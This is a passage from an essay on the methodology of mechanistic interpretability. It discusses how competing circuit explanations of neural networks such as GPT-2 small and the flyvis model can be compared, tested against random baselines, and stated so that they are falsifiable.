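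The logarithmic prediction also has an exception. Networks with one hidden layer and no trained encoding of the inputs learn every possible frequency (29 for a dial of 59). McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a layer or a trained encoding reduces the number to a few, but they do not know why. The theory also doesn't specify what number multiplies the logarithm, so refuting its claim about growth would take a trend over many dial sizes rather than a count for one.

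A follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), states more exactly what the networks might share. It treats the two inputs as a pair of angles, which together mark a point on a torus, the surface of a ring. It hypothesizes that every network studied approximates the same map from the torus to a circle, but by different intermediate steps. The map adds the two angles, so saying that a network approximates it adds little to saying that the network places numbers on circles and gets the sums right. The clock and pizza explanations differ in the intermediate steps they propose.

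McCracken and colleagues conjectured that networks trained on any group use cosets or approximate cosets. They cited Stander and colleagues' permutation networks as support and acknowledged that they had not tested the groups in between. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also covers every finite group, but it is about whether networks learn the group's basic matrix representations, the feature that Chughtai and colleagues emphasised. Both descriptions could be right, as they were for Wu and colleagues' 100 networks. But the coset property alone did not guarantee any accuracy for any of those networks, so even if the conjecture is true, much of each network's algorithm would remain unexplained.

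## Large models, where the rivals cannot be listed

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, but Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counted 32,491 connections between its attention heads and other large components. Any subset of these connections could be proposed as a circuit, and the number of subsets has 9,781 digits. Méloux and colleagues could search networks of a few units exhaustively, but nobody can search this many subsets.

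The rivals to an explanation of a large model cannot all be listed, so researchers compare the explanation with a sample of them. The sample may be random circuits of the same size, networks with random weights, or a few named alternatives.

### Random circuits of the same size

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how four language models distinguish living things from objects. When the circuit found in each model first recovered 85% of the model's performance, it scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher than circuits made of randomly chosen connections, which recovered essentially nothing.

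Beating random sets of the same size is a low bar for a circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets, although many of the circuits differed from one another in structure. The comparison therefore gave no reason to prefer one circuit over another.

Random circuits are weak rivals. Suppose a behaviour in GPT-2 small needs three particular connections, and extra ones do no harm. A random circuit of 500 connections contains all three about once in 276,000 draws, so all 100 circuits in a random sample will almost certainly fail. Yet more than 10^1,100 circuits of that size contain all three and would work. Outperforming the sample excludes the hypothesis that any 500 connections would do, which hardly anyone believed, but it doesn't exclude any of the working circuits.

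Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made an early attempt to ask for more. They allowed the random circuits to come from different distributions, so that the comparison could be made harder, and they added three tests against an ideal:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit is as likely to outperform the full model as the other way round.
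- Independence: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on an input is unrelated to how well the full model did.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing one from a random path added as padding.

Shi and colleagues applied these three tests to six circuits. The two that programmers had written into a network by hand passed all three. The four that researchers had discovered in trained models all failed the equivalence test. Of these, the circuit for continuing repeated patterns passed the other two tests, and the one for completing code documentation passed only the minimality test. The circuits for comparing years and for identifying indirect objects failed all three. Shi and colleagues still found that the discovered circuits were far better than random ones.

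A circuit passes unless the data show a departure from the ideal, so a small or noisy sample makes passing easier. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that did much better than the model on half the inputs and much worse on the other half would pass.

The faithfulness score used in many such comparisons can also misrank circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size by how well they reproduce a model's behaviour on new inputs, and checks whether faithfulness ranks them the same way. In one pool of circuits, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 24.4% of comparisons when researchers filled in the rest of the network with values from other inputs, and in 46.2% when they filled it in with averages. Random ranking would give 50%.

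### Networks with random weights

A method might also produce plausible explanations of anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which methods produced such explanations for untrained networks. Maps of the pixels that supposedly drove a decision can still look plausible after someone randomises the weights. Sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of a few features, have found apparently meaningful features in random language models. Sutter and colleagues showed with their flexible maps that causal methods can have the same problem.

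The suggested remedy is to run the same method on many networks with the same architecture and random weights. If *b* out of *B* random networks score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + *b*) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 random networks, none of which matches the real one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three trials of this test with linear probes, which read information off a network's activations. One probe classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. It did much better than guessing at every layer, but it did not do significantly better than probes on the 100 random networks at any layer. A second probe identified parts of speech, and it beat the probes on the random networks only at BERT's middle layers.

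The other layers do contain information about parts of speech, but training may not have put it there. Each word enters the network as its own list of numbers, and a probe can often still identify the word after random layers have scrambled those numbers.

In the third trial, the researchers kept the trained word vectors of a small model, Pythia-160m, and randomised only the layers after them. They then trained a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The probe explained about 45% of the variation using the word vectors alone and 38% using the last random layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. This comparison isolates what the later layers add, which a comparison with a fully random model can't do.

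If an explanation scores better on a trained network than on fully random ones, we can exclude the possibility that the architecture and the inputs alone would have produced such a good score. But this comparison doesn't help us choose between two explanations of the same trained network. In a network trained on exclusive-or, one group of units may perfectly match the not-both algorithm and another the either-alone algorithm, and both matches could score better than any found in the random networks.

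*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also claims that full randomisation leaves no such artefacts, which is slightly too strong. A test with a threshold of 0.05 can still let through one artefact in twenty, and a researcher who tries many probes will find some.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes, more broadly, treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would declare their questions, their measure of error, and the explanations they will consider. The best of these explanations would be the one with the lowest average error, and researchers would report how uncertain they are about it.

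The smallest example is a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The output therefore always equals X. A candidate circuit is any subset of the two units, with the units outside it set to 0.

If we judge the four circuits only by the network's output, three are perfect: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest of these leaves A and B tied. Because they are mirror images, no measure of simplicity that treats them alike can break the tie.

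Requiring each circuit to also predict what happens when someone changes one unit eliminates the smaller circuits, as it did in the six-component network. Setting either A or B to 1 makes the network output 1 whatever X is, and only the circuit with both units predicts this in both cases.

Adding questions can only shorten the list of perfect explanations, but researchers can also get a unique winner by considering fewer explanations. Someone who admits only "A alone" and asks only about ordinary outputs will find that it has zero error. The proposal allows this as long as researchers state the restriction, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. That is reasonable, but van Fraassen's worry about the best of a bad lot still applies. A large remaining error shows that the list is inadequate, but the list may be incomplete even when the error is small.

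### A few named alternatives

One well-chosen rival can be more useful than thousands of random ones if an experiment can distinguish it from the favoured explanation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has learned, cells in both halves of its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. Each half might maintain this activity by itself, both might store it as backups for each other, or each might depend on the other.

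When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. So either half could keep the activity going, and the connection between them let one restore the other. This answer combined two of the named alternatives, so a short list may not contain the truth even when the experiment is good.

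Hu and colleagues want researchers who study networks to work the same way. Several accounts of what a component does may predict the same damage from removing it, so showing that the component matters is not enough. Removal also tests how the rest of the system reacts. Zebra finches stop singing properly as soon as experimenters silence a certain brain region, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. In language models, later attention heads can partly make up for one that an experimenter has removed. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating what operation a component performs, then deriving which quantities should change under an intervention and which should not.

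They also treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis. An experimenter who considers only rival circuits has already excluded, without evidence, explanations in terms of patterns across a whole layer.

### How much depends on the analyst

Two teams can study the same behaviour and disagree because they measured different things. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions. A third paper found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods differed.

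Even the word "faithful" allows this. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their work concerns explanations that pick out important parts of the input, not circuits, but the problem is easy to see there. Suppose a model is 95% confident that "superb, wonderful and never dull" is praise:

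| Word picked out | Confidence if we keep only this word | Confidence if we delete it |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 90% | 90% |
| never | 50% | 40% |

"Superb" is the better explanation if we ask which word is sufficient, and "never" if we ask which is necessary.

Mahale measured how much such choices affect conclusions about a circuit. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and the same tool would file the same statement. The model was GPT-2 small, and its task was to finish sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary".

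Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the values that replace removed parts, the score and the sample of sentences. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and registered the plan in advance. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

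Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41%, was that the behaviour is in a widely distributed set of early components. The second most common, at 28%, was that it is in a few late ones. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The choice of score had the most influence, and making everyone use the same one reduced the disagreement to 59.4%.

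Much of this disagreement is due to circuit size. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small got the right name only about half the time, so some of the disagreement is between circuits that explain very little. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections yielded the same statement, but so did all random circuits that large, because they touch every component. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1%.

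The corresponding figure for random circuits was about 38%. The discovered circuits did better, but analysts who relied on them would still have contradicted each other more than a quarter of the time.

Mahale's circuits do not seem to be different routes to the same computation, unlike those in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. When Mahale checked which sentences each circuit got right, any two circuits agreed on about 60% of sentences, which is almost exactly what we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. The study covers one model and one task, and half of the surviving circuits came from one of the four scores, because the other three rejected most of their candidates. Mahale has planned a repeat on Pythia-160m but has not yet run it.

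Like the claims about the 85 exclusive-or circuits, these statements conflict only if each analyst presents a circuit as the way the model does the task. But a regulator wants to know how the model does the task. If we can say no more than "mainly early or mainly late", we have excluded only the middle layers.

### Fifty models of a fly's eye

Retraining a model adds another source of variation, even if its wiring stays fixed. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studies flyvis, a network whose connections follow the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system. The developers of flyvis trained 50 versions of it to estimate motion. Experimenters can switch off any of its 64 cell types by name, but there are still trillions of combinations to try.

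Dhawan asked which cell types are enough to keep the fly's motion detectors, T4 and T5, tuned to their usual directions. A set of types passed if at least six of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes stayed close to their tuning in the full model. Starting from 21 core types, a greedy search added the best single type at each step. It found a passing set within 15 additions in 25 of the 50 models. One type, Mi1, appeared in all 25 sets, but much of the rest of each set varied. Because the search considered only one addition at a time, its failures in the other 25 models don't prove that no suitable set exists.

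Biologists already have a candidate set, the cell types that anatomy suggests are responsible for motion vision. Dhawan compared it with 20 random sets of the same size in each model. The anatomical set outscored every random set in 35 of the 50 models but passed the test in only four. Nearly all the random sets scored zero, so preserving the tuning of one or two subtypes was usually enough to outscore them.

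Another result shows that a circuit can pass a test even if it could not work on its own. Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that reproduced the model's behaviour when every other connection carried its average value for the same film. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, typically with four or five connections. Only three of those sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output. In the other 13, the information about the film came from the averages.

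The results also depended on how the experimenters defined importance. A quick method for estimating each connection's effect had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects when it assumed the same replacement values as the experiment, and 0.13 when it assumed zeros. Dhawan concluded that a claim should name the model family, the intervention, the units of description and the particular trained network. "Flyvis needs T4 and T5 to see motion" would be too broad, because although silencing their output severely damaged motion estimates in 40 of the models, two still passed.

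### What a claim should state

Lin and Liu propose that researchers state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, what strategy they use to support it. In the main text, researchers should list their assumptions, give a way to test each one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if it fails. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, Lin and Liu would list three assumptions: the circuit contains every route by which the model does the task, patching does not activate parallel routes, and the chosen score captures the behaviour.

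They have extended their audit of ten papers to 30 more and again found no section on such assumptions. But the coders read only the abstracts of those 30, and an abstract would seldom mention such a section, so this adds little evidence. The coders also judged that 19 to 26 of the 30 papers offered a good score in place of an argument about causes, depending on how strictly they applied the rule.

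Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify the exact quantity a study estimates, the interventions that define it, and the class of explanations that the evidence cannot separate. Suppose adding a certain pattern to a model's activations makes the model refuse requests. This shows that a change at that place affects refusal under the tested conditions, but the model may normally refuse by a different route, or have more than one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes".

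Reporting that class shows readers which rivals a study has failed to exclude, which can be more informative than reporting a favoured hypothesis. But the class only covers rivals someone has thought of, so the catch-all hypothesis remains.

Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks run the same algorithm without first identifying the algorithm. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In Popper's terms, the two interpretations forbid the same networks. The relabelled gates in the exclusive-or network are equivalent in this sense.

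To estimate equivalence, they make variants of each network by altering parts that its circuit does not use. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. A score of 1 means that neither resemblance is stronger overall, as we would expect if both networks run the same algorithm, and a score of 0 means that one is always stronger.

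They tried this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting scored 0.01 against counting. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 across the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If this method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But to make the variants, researchers must already know which parts a circuit does not use. For the language models, that information came from earlier circuit studies, which may be wrong in the ways Mahale describes.

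### One true algorithm, a useful one or a simple one

Some researchers are realists about mechanisms, meaning they think a network runs a particular algorithm. On this view, when two explanations conflict, at most one is right, even if it is hard to tell which. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't dispute this, but points out that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. I think the realist can fairly reply that this is a reason to design better experiments, and that the toy network with units A and B had a definite answer that the first test missed.

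Pragmatists judge an explanation by what people can do with it. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that researchers should measure progress by results on practical test tasks, chosen so that success on them would bring researchers closer to a final goal. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task carries over only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail at the goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that stopped working when the data changed. A pragmatist can respond by adding a harder test task, and may never need to decide what the network is doing. But each new task is then a potential falsifier of the claim that the method will help, so the two sides differ less in practice than in principle.

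Others choose the simplest explanation that fits. This is fine as a stated preference, but it can leave ties, as it did with A and B, and it gives the wrong answer when a network does something in a needlessly complicated way.

### A circuit claim written out

Suppose a search has picked out a group of attention heads, H, in GPT-2 small. To show readers what their claim about the indirect-object task excludes, researchers could say that H, and no other part of the model, signals to the later layers whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence.

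The base sentence is "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Researchers run it with the activations of H taken from a source sentence. They use two kinds of source, and three named claims predict different answers:

| Claim about H | Source: "When Anna and Tom …, Tom gave a drink to" | Source: "When Tom and Anna …, Tom gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| It carries the place of the answer | John | Mary |
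| It carries the name itself | Anna | Anna |
| It plays no part | Mary | Mary |

The outcome space consists of 100 runs with each kind of source, using names that were not used to find H. Each run has four possible results: the three names in the table, or anything else. The claim about place forbids more than ten wrong predictions in either set of 100, so it permits fewer than one in 10⁸⁴ of the possible tables of results. More importantly, no table satisfies more than one of the three claims.

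The usual baseline, a random group of heads, would probably behave as the last row predicts, so it is already among the rivals. The second kind of source checks whether the swap itself disturbs the model. The answer is in the same place, so swapping H should change nothing. If the answers change anyway, the swap may be disturbing the model. The researchers should also report how often other defensible search settings pick out the same heads.

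The claim excludes nothing about other kinds of sentence, other models or a retrained GPT-2. It also doesn't specify how the heads in H work out the place of the answer. If the first kind of source gave "John" 60 times and "Mary" 40 times, all three claims would be false. Another group of heads might then do part of the job, and the researchers would have to find it and add it to the table.
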